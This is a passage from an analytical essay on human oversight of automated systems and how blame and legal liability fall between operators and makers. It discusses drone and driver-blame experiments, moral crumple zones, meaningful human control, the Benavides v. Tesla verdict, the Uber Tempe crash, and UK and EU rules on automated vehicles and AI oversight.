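Accuracy over the first nine flights also rose only when participants had one option, because that option was always right. Cutting six options to two didn't help, even though someone guessing at random would be right one time in six with six options and half the time with two. The likely reason is that the AI removed the least suitable actions first, and participants would mostly have avoided those anyway.

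The only restriction that improved decisions was the one that left the person no choice. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight in such a case. They also conclude that designers can safely remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains.

The forced crash makes that conclusion less secure. In the tenth and last flight, participants with six options had no more power to save the drone than participants with one, but they felt more responsible because they *seemed* to have a choice. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, and the results of this flight suggest that pseudo-choices would at least make overseers feel more responsible.

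Participants with several options had also made more wrong decisions before the tenth flight, so they had probably already crashed the drone, while those with one option had seen few crashes or none until the AI's choice failed. Participants rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", and some may have been thinking of an earlier crash that really was their fault. Comparing only people who had not crashed the drone before the tenth flight would remove this problem.

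Participants in every group could also reject all the actions, but they rarely did: in 22 of 700 decisions in the group with one option, and in 6 to 11 of 700 in each of the other groups. (These figures add up to 50, although the paper's discussion gives the total as 44.) Rejecting everything didn't help a drone in trouble. The option to refuse is much more useful when nothing bad happens while the person thinks. This is often true for a coding agent's user, because her files usually stay as they were if she refuses an edit.

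The paper contradicts itself on whether participants overseeing the AI held it more responsible when they felt less responsible themselves. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's and its developer's responsibility did not differ between groups. The results confirm this for the developer but report a significant difference for the AI between participants with one option and those with six. The text doesn't specify which of these two groups held the AI more responsible. If it was the group with one option, participants shifted responsibility from themselves to the AI. If the abstract is right, they felt less responsible without holding the AI or its developer more responsible, which is closer to a responsibility gap.

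### Feeling in control beside a machine that could act

Psychologists call the feeling of causing what happens the sense of agency. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people, but as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency* points out, "Did you do that?" is a strange question when nobody else could have done it, so researchers also use indirect measures. One of the most common is temporal binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they are.

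Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, used both methods. Participants watched a circle grow on a screen and pressed a key to stop it. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if the circle turned red first. They worked alone in some rounds and with a partner called Bobby in others. Bobby was a program with a smiling face that could also stop the circle. The researchers set Bobby to act in 30 per cent of rounds, and only when the circle was close to its maximum size.

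When a participant stopped the circle, a tone sounded, and the circle changed colour up to about a second later. Participants held down the space bar for as long as they thought that interval had lasted. If the real interval was 1,000 milliseconds and a participant held the bar for 900, the score was 0.9. Lower scores mean stronger binding. Participants then rated their control over the outcome on a scale from 1 to 100.

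| | Alone | Bobby could only watch | Bobby could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control rating, first experiment (123 people) | 69 | – | 63 |
| Control rating, second experiment (102 people) | 72 | 70 | 62 |
| Interval score, first experiment | 0.98 | – | 0.91 |
| Interval score, second experiment | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

People felt less in control when Bobby could act, but not when it could only watch. The analysis used only ratings that people gave just after stopping the circle themselves. The key worked the same way whether or not Bobby was there.

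The binding scores moved in the opposite direction. Le and colleagues take this to show a stronger unconscious sense of agency, perhaps because pressing the key is more of a choice when someone else might do it for you. The evidence for this is weaker. In the second experiment, the scores did not differ significantly between an active Bobby and a watching Bobby, so the data don't show that the effect depends on Bobby's ability to act. Researchers also disagree about what binding measures. As Le and colleagues acknowledge, it occurs even when one event causes another without anyone intending it, so it may reflect causation more than agency.

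Earlier results don't agree with these either. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which people with a computer partner showed no binding, even when they knew they had caused the tone themselves. The two measures can also give different results when both partners are human. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency in embodied joint* mentions an experiment in which followers felt less responsible than leaders for a tone but showed about the same binding.

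The drop in felt control is better supported. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis, found it in three experiments, whether participants believed their partner was a human, a robot or a preprogrammed computer. However, Le and colleagues cite a study by Ciardo and others in which a robot lowered felt control but a mechanical pump did not. Bobby was more like the robot, because participants learned that it would feel "sad" if nobody stopped the circle. The researchers described this detail to Dolan (2026) in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*. A plain automatic cut-off might have lowered felt control less.

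If the result carries over to cars, a driver whose car can brake by itself will feel a little less in control than one whose car only warns her, even when she brakes first. That could matter if she then leaves more to the car. But participants rated control, not responsibility, and feeling in control is a poor guide to actual control. Bobby's partners felt less in control even though their key worked perfectly. Faas and colleagues' participants felt responsible for a crash that none of their six options could have prevented.

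### Blame for the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the person operating it can take the blame even though she had little control over it. This can happen without anyone planning it. Elish calls the operator a moral crumple zone because she protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

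Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days before, and nothing in the control room showed its position.

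The operators also had no instrument that directly showed how much cooling water was left, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically, and over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's organisation, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish points out that this explanation omits the role of the plant's managers, who had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. It also omits the design of the control room, which hid the information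 the operators needed most.

The operators at Three Mile Island could control the pumps, and the plant might have recovered on its own if they had left the pumps alone. But they didn't know what was happening. Whether to excuse them therefore depends on whether a competent operator could have worked it out from those instruments, and Elish's description suggests that this was very hard. It can be fair to blame the operators for part of the accident, but it is unfair to blame only them when another crew in the same room might well have done the same.

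Elish sees the same pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. On an Airbus, the pilots operate a computer that moves the control surfaces, which makes it harder to say how much of what the aircraft does is up to them. A less dramatic case is the dairy in Douer, Redlich and Meyer's study, where most employees held a fictional operator responsible for obeying a false alert, although the calculated best policy was always to obey.

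### Drivers who had no time

A driver who supervises an automated car may understand the situation and have a working brake pedal but get no time to use it. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked whether people take this into account. In their vignette study, a car has driven itself without trouble for a long time when it meets a situation it can't handle. It signals the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes.

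The story had five versions. In one, Robyn was paying full attention. In two, Robyn was briefly distracted by looking for a podcast or wondering what to have for dinner. In the other two, Robyn was reading news articles or daydreaming about a holiday, which were meant to be longer distractions. Fifty people read each version, and 238 of the 250 passed the attention checks. They rated how aware Robyn was, how able Robyn was to take control, and how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer were, on scales from 0 to 100.

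In the paper's statistical model, the driver's baseline rating is 78, the car's is about 65 points lower, and the manufacturer's is about 56 points lower. The same coefficients give ratings of about 70 for an attentive Robyn and about 85 for a distracted one.

Participants understood that distraction makes it harder to take over. By the same calculation, they rated a distracted Robyn about 46 points less aware than an attentive one and about 34 points less able to take control. But their ratings of Robyn's ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held Robyn, and they didn't shift responsibility to the car or its maker when Robyn was less able. Whether Robyn had chosen the distraction made no significant difference either.

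Beckers and colleagues think this is unreasonable, because a driver's responsibility should match her ability to control the car. That is too simple as a general rule, because an inability can be a person's own fault, just as ignorance can. A driver who starts reading the news when she should be watching the road is to blame for her inability to control the car. The daydreaming driver has a better excuse, because people don't usually decide to let their minds wander, and watching a machine work properly for hours makes daydreaming more likely.

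The participants seem most unfair to the attentive Robyn, who did everything the car's maker asks of a driver and still got about 70 points. But the participants weren't told how many seconds Robyn had to react. Some may have assumed that an attentive driver could have reacted in time, which would make their judgement less harsh than it looks.

The wording of the stories may also have hidden some effects. In the paper's list of scenarios, the long and short daydreams both take Robyn's attention off the road "for a few seconds". If participants read that version, it is not surprising that the length of the distraction made no significant difference.

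Many participants justified their ratings by saying that the driver had chosen to use such a car and should know from the manual that she has to supervise it. Beckers and colleagues reply that even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long. If most people can't do what the manual demands, it gives us little reason to blame the driver and more reason to blame whoever wrote it. The few participants who mentioned human limits held the driver less responsible. More people might do so if they knew about the research on these limits, but the study didn't tell participants about it. Most participants also had little experience to go on, since 201 of the 250 had never or rarely driven a partially automated car.

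### What meaningful control requires

If a brake pedal or an approval button doesn't give a person enough control, one proposed standard is "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and many governments agreed that humans must keep such control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) complained that nobody had explained the phrase in enough detail for engineers to design for it.

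They say that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control. She may be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter most. She may have too little information, as when her job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Or she may be unable to judge what the system can really do.

Their own account adapts a theory of free will by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person can be responsible for an action that has ordinary causes, provided she guides it in the right way. Roughly, the process that produces the action must respond to reasons, and it must be her own. For machines, this becomes two conditions:

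- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study with physicians, quotes a fuller version, which requires a "proper moral understanding" on that person's part.

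In the fatal 2016 crash of a car on autopilot, the system mistook a white truck for sky. It failed the tracking condition because it didn't respond to the fact that mattered most. A manufacturer that sells such a system to drivers who don't know its limits risks failing the tracing condition, unless someone at the company understands those limits and accepts responsibility for them.

### The rushed approver

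Suppose a programmer uses a coding agent that asks for her permission 200 times a day. Spending two minutes on each request would take six hours and 40 minutes, so she gives each one about three seconds. One request is to run a clean-up script that deletes old test files, as she wants, but also the only copy of some customer records. She approves it, as she approved the 80 requests before it.

Her situation is common wherever people supervise fast machines. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains why critics think that requiring a human operator in the chain of decisions leading to an attack is not enough. Operators get limited information and little time, and they tend to accept what the system proposes. Giving them a complete picture would use up the time the system is meant to save. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed,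 Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research in several fields, adds that better explanations may not solve the problem, because overloaded users can tire of detailed explanations and then trust the system more than they should.

Under the tracking condition, the customer records in the folder should have changed how the agent and the approval step together behaved. The agent could have checked the folder and stopped, or the programmer could have read the script and refused. Neither happened, so the condition was not met. Her click would have helped only if there had been a real chance that she would withhold it for the right reason.

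Tracing is less clear. The programmer knew that scripts can delete files, but the request didn't show her which files this one would delete. If the agent's developer knew that users approve such requests without reading them, the deletion can be traced to the developer. But if the developer assumed that users read everything, and the programmer assumed that the agent had already checked, nobody had the required understanding and this condition fails too.

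An agent that ran unattended but always stopped at customer records would do better on tracking than this supervised one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept this, since they argue that designers can and should combine high autonomy with human control. Requiring approval is one way to make a system respond to people's reasons, but it works badly with 200 requests a day.

An employer can't tell from a high approval rate whether the programmer is really deciding, just as a high rate of agreement with her software doesn't show whether the doctor is. The employer could learn more by slipping in 20 harmless requests that any attentive user would refuse. If the programmer catches 18, her control is real, but if she catches only two, the approval step mostly produces a record that she approved. Even a careful approver can judge only the actions that the agent submits to her.

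Observers may make few allowances for a rushed approver. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, reports two vignette experiments with 780 participants in total. In both, an AI at a hospital wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants judged the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

In the first experiment, participants judged the nurse almost the same whether the AI needed her authorisation for each decision or she only stepped in when necessary. Only removing her from the process made a large difference. The second experiment also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it didn't, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but they blamed the nurse no less. So observers do notice bad design and blame those behind it, but this doesn't reduce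 the blame for the person closest to the harm, like the nurse or the programmer, much as Elish would expect.

### Whose reasons should the system track?

The main objection to this account is that "the relevant reasons" may not settle what a system should do. The physician study points out that someone has to decide whose reasons count, and which ones, and therefore which norms and values the system should follow. The programmer wants to free up disk space. Her employer may want to keep the old files for an audit, and a customer may want her records deleted. An agent that responds to one of them will disappoint another. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* names this problem in its title.

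*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* suggests a reply by describing tracking as a matter of degree and relating it to a system's *designated* controllers. On this reading, the condition doesn't have to settle every moral disagreement. Once someone has decided who the controllers are, we can ask how closely the system's behaviour changes when their reasons change. For example, a company could rank the audit above disk space and test whether the agent keeps the files.

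The reply works well inside an organisation that can set priorities, but less well for the customer, who had no part in choosing the controllers. An agent could track its controllers' reasons perfectly and treat everyone else badly, so we can use this version of tracking to establish who is in control, but not whether they use that control well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote of relevant *moral* reasons, which seems to be a stronger condition. The objection therefore has most force against their version, and the reply meets it partly by weakening the condition.

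### Judgements that nobody owns

The programmer's click at least marks a moment of approval, but much work with AI has no such moment. *When No One Owns the Judgment* uses the term "contribution dissolution" for collaborations in which you can no longer tell from the finished work how its judgements came about. A person may write every sentence of a text whose main idea and standards came from an AI, or plan a text in detail and leave all the writing to an AI.

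The paper focuses more on unowned judgements than on who contributed what. These judgements enter important work without anyone who can answer for them. The main example is peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers. For its 2026 meeting, the machine-learning conference ICML banned language models in one group of reviews and allowed limited help from them in another. It then used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result.

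Catching these reviewers shows that they broke a rule, but not whether they understood their own reviews. One reviewer might use an AI to polish a criticism she worked out herself and can defend. Another might submit an AI's objection that she couldn't explain if the paper's author challenged it. Both used AI, but only the second has given up the judgement she was supposed to make. Even a complete log of a reviewer's session wouldn't show whether she understood her review, since she might have taken an objection from the AI and then checked it thoroughly.

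Instead, the paper proposes "ownership checkpoints" at the decisions that matter most. In peer review, these decisions could include assessing a paper's novelty and making the final recommendation. At each checkpoint, a person must be able to explain the judgement, endorse it, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections. Similarly, the programmer's employer could cut most of her 200 daily requests by asking her to approve only actions that delete data, spend money or publish something. If ten requests a day remained, she could spend 40 minutes on each in the time it would take to spend two minutes on each of the 200.

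Checkpoints also depend on people being honest about where a judgement came from, and people may have reasons not to be. The paper cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI for drafting and translation but were often reluctant to tell colleagues, who might think them lazy or careless. If people lose credit for disclosing that they used AI, they will use private tools that leave no record at work.

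The paper argues from two illustrative cases and doesn't test its proposal. People may confirm that they understand and endorse a judgement as quickly as they now click "approve". To prevent this, a checkpoint would have to ask for something a careless person couldn't supply, such as a reviewer's own answer to the author's reply, and allow enough time to produce it. Otherwise the institution would get only a signature, and the person who signed would become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a judgement they had little control over.

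## How the law divides liability between user and maker

A court has to decide who pays for a crash even when people disagree about who is to blame. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when his car killed a woman. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found him 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent.

### A dropped phone on Card Sound Road

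Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts in a pretrial ruling, the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was steering and had limited his speed to 45 miles per hour. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62. A message on the display warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal.

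About a minute later, he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a visual alert, which a driver looking at the floor was unlikely to see.

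McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which was about 11 seconds of travel at his speed. He also knew that stopping at signs was his job and not the car's. Autopilot is a level 2 system on the SAE scale, so its driver must supervise it constantly. Unlike the attentive driver in Beckers and colleagues' study, McGee had plenty of time to prevent the crash.

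But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Bloom wrote that a reasonable juror might see him as a captain who accepted final responsibility but believed his first mate could step in. In a level 2 system, the human must instead be ready to step in for the machine.

### What each side argued

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. They had sued McGee separately and settled with him (Fortune, 2025), so he was not a defendant at the trial. Bloom had dismissed their claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but let them argue that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers about its dangers.

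Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. A design is defective under the first if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. It is defective under the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Neither test requires the maker to produce the safest possible design.

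The plaintiffs' experts criticised three features of the car:

- **Where Autopilot worked.** The owner's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. The experts testified that General Motors already restricted its own system, Super Cruise, to suitable roads.
- **How it checked on the driver.** In three months, the car had shut McGee out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on using it. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already been shut out once and was one warning away from a second time.
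- **How it reacted to hazards.** The car detected the obstacles but neither braked nor sounded an alarm.

They also argued that the name "Autopilot" and statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had encouraged drivers to rely on the system too much. McGee denied that Musk's statements had influenced his decision to buy the car. His denial weakens the link between those statements and this crash, but it doesn't affect the test of what an *ordinary* consumer would expect.

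In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash because he was speeding, looking for his phone and pressing the accelerator. It said no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, and that tests showed none of the most advanced 2019 cars could have avoided the crash at that speed. It also warned that makers will stop adding safety features if they have to pay whenever a reckless driver overrides one.

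The tests answer the criticism about braking well, but they don't answer the other two. If the car had refused to run Autopilot on that road, McGee would have had to steer for himself, and he might not have reached for the phone, or he might have reached for it anyway. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that drivers without Autopilot get distracted by phones, and that some run the same stop sign. The argument about causes therefore depended on what McGee would have done in a different car, which nobody could test.

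Tesla had made much the same argument before the trial, and Bloom had rejected it. Under Florida law, an injury can have several legal causes, as long as each contributed substantially. The plaintiffs only had to show that a defect was more likely than not one of them. McGee admitted that he was responsible for driving safely, but that did not make him solely responsible for the crash.

### What 33 per cent costs

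The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, and Tesla owes a third of that. McGee will not pay the rest because he was not a defendant (Reuters, 2025). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which McGee's share of the fault does not reduce. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million of the $329 million total, or 74 per cent, although the jury found it 33 per cent responsible.

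Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Failing that, it wanted her to remove the punitive damages or limit them, relying on a cap in Florida law and on the US Constitution. It also pointed out that the jury had valued Angulo's losses at $70 million when his own side had asked for $54 million. The amount Tesla pays depends heavily on which of these arguments succeeds:

| Outcome | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
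|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $43m | $200m | $243m |
| Punitive damages capped at three times compensation | $43m | $128m | $170m |
| Punitive damages limited to the amount of compensation | $43m | $43m | $85m |
| Same limit, and total losses reduced to $69 million | $23m | $23m | $46m |
| No punitive damages | $43m | none | $43m |

(The totals are calculated from unrounded figures.)

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia took Tesla's side and asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the cap of three times compensation,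 as reported in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

The victims' side replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot's safety claims misled McGee (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), so the court could still change the judgment or throw it out.

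If McGee had been the one injured and had sued Tesla, his 67 per cent share of the fault would have barred him from recovering anything in most states, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla completely. The Benavides verdict is some evidence against Rahwan's worry that juries will absolve technology, but it may have depended heavily on the victims being bystanders.

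### The test driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a year before McGee's crash, a car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, alone behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. She was streaming the television show *The Voice* on her phone and looked down repeatedly. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the show and had been reading work messages on another device.

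The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated, published its findings in November 2019. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Its design didn't account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second, which Uber had programmed it to do to prevent needless hard stops. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

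The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. But the investigators also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, hardly checking on its operators, and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

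Only Vasquez faced prosecution. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and in March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor announced she had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

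Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone, because she had one task and a working brake pedal, and she neglected the task. But the people who removed her colleague and disabled a safety feature also made a death more likely, and none of them faced charges. That may be partly because criminal law usually requires a guilty act by a particular person, while Uber's failings were spread over many decisions by many people. A civil jury like the one in Miami can divide fault between a driver and a company, but a criminal court can't convict a driver of only a share of an offence.

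### Britain's user-in-charge

McGee and Vasquez both had to watch a machine that did most of the driving. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally while nobody controls it or monitors the road in case they need to step in immediately. If the driver must monitor it, the car is only assisting her and she remains legally responsible for how it drives, even if she hasn't touched the wheel for an hour.

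The government authorises each type of car that passes the test. A company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, must take responsibility for the car as the "authorised self-driving entity". The company must show that it is competent and financially sound, keep the car up to the test's standard while it is authorised, and share safety information with the regulator. If the car breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false safety information, can be a crime.

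Some authorised cars will still need a person who can take over. While the self-driving feature is engaged, the Act calls this person the *user-in-charge*. She sits where she could control the car but isn't controlling it, and she has immunity from offences that arise from the way it drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the authorities deal with the company instead of her.

The immunity can end if the car issues a "transition demand", a signal that she must take control within a set period. The car must be able to get her attention, give her enough time to prepare and keep driving safely in the meantime. Once that period ends, she is responsible for the driving again, whether or not she has taken over. The company must also design the car to cope safely if she fails to respond, so her failure doesn't excuse a design that lets the car keep driving until it crashes.

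A user-in-charge also keeps duties unrelated to steering or braking. She must have insurance and a roadworthy car. She must also be fit to drive, because she may have to take over, so the immunity doesn't cover being drunk in the driver's seat.

Compensation is governed separately by an Act of 2018. When an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims, who don't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. However, the insurer need not compensate a user for her own injuries if the accident happened entirely because she negligently let the car drive itself when it wasn't appropriate.

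The Act also covers misleading marketing, which the Benavides jury heard a lot about. Ministers can reserve certain words and symbols for authorised cars, and it is an offence to market a car in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. Whether using the name "Autopilot" would break these rules depends on the regulations and on how a company uses it.

Most of this has not yet taken effect. The British government planned to allow driverless pilot services from spring 2026 and to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody can yet claim the user-in-charge immunity.

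### What the EU requires of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as software that assesses whether a person should get a loan. Cars fall largely outside the articles discussed here because separate vehicle-safety laws cover them, so the bank employee and the AI in Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments are a better example.

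Article 14 concerns the design of the system. Its provider must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
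- decide not to use the system, or ignore, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 sets out the duties of the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer" in the Act), which in this example is the bank. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

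Together, these duties rule out many arrangements that give a person control in name only. Suppose the bank gives a loan officer 1,000 automated recommendations a day and a button marked "reject". In an eight-hour shift, she has about half a minute for each. The system may satisfy Article 14, since she can override any recommendation, but the bank would struggle to argue that it gives her the support Article 26 requires. The articles set no minimum time per decision, so a regulator or court would have to decide how much time is enough.

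None of this applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. It postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including credit assessment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The two articles also don't specify who compensates an applicant whom the bank wrongly rejects. A bank that neglects its duties under Article 26 can face a fine, but the money doesn't go to the applicant. National law, not these articles, determines whether the loan officer is personally liable if she misses a mistake. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

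A revised EU directive on defective products fills part of the gap for products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers software, and it makes manufacturers liable for injury and some other kinds of damage without proof of carelessness. Unlike the Florida approach, it requires the manufacturer to compensate the victim in full when a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury. Applying this rule to the Benavides jury's findings, a European court could order the carmaker to pay for all of the victims' losses instead of a third, and the carmaker could then try to recover some of the money from the driver. The directive doesn't help the rejected loan applicant much, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

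### Whether the power to intervene is enough

These four examples involve different kinds of law, but each has a person who could have stopped the machine or would be able to:

| | Who could intervene | Is that enough to make them liable? |
|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | McGee | No. The jury faulted a driver who should have been watching, and also the maker |
| Uber in Tempe | Vasquez | No court ruled on this. She pleaded guilty after neglecting her job of watching |
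| Automated Vehicles Act | User-in-charge | No, not for the driving, unless a transition demand has run out |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseer | The articles don't say |

McGee and Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, and their power to brake mattered because it meant they could have done what that duty required. A passenger in the front seat can usually grab the wheel, but she has no such duty, and nobody would expect a court to hold her liable for every crash she might have prevented that way.

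The British immunity wouldn't have helped McGee or Vasquez. McGee's car needed constant supervision, so it would have failed the Act's self-driving test. Vasquez was there to monitor the road and step in, so her car would have failed it too. The Act protects people who haven't been asked to monitor the car, so a company can't rely on a human monitor and also call its car self-driving.

The hardest case for the British rule is a user-in-charge who looks up, sees the car heading for a child and does nothing. No transition demand has sounded, so she appears to keep her immunity from driving offences. If the law punished her for failing to react, careful users would have to watch the road all the time, and companies could again blame them for not watching. Her immunity may still seem outrageous, but it only prevents the state from prosecuting her for driving offences. Most people would still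 blame her morally, and with good reason, because she knew what was about to happen and could have prevented it by pressing a pedal.

The driver at the foggy junction would get no immunity either, since her assistant only warns her and she does all the driving. If the assistant gave no warning and she crashed, a court would first ask whether a careful driver would have entered the junction in that visibility. A Florida jury could also ask whether an ordinary buyer would have expected the device to detect a car in fog. If the maker had advertised that ability, the maker's share of the fault could be substantial even though only she could brake.
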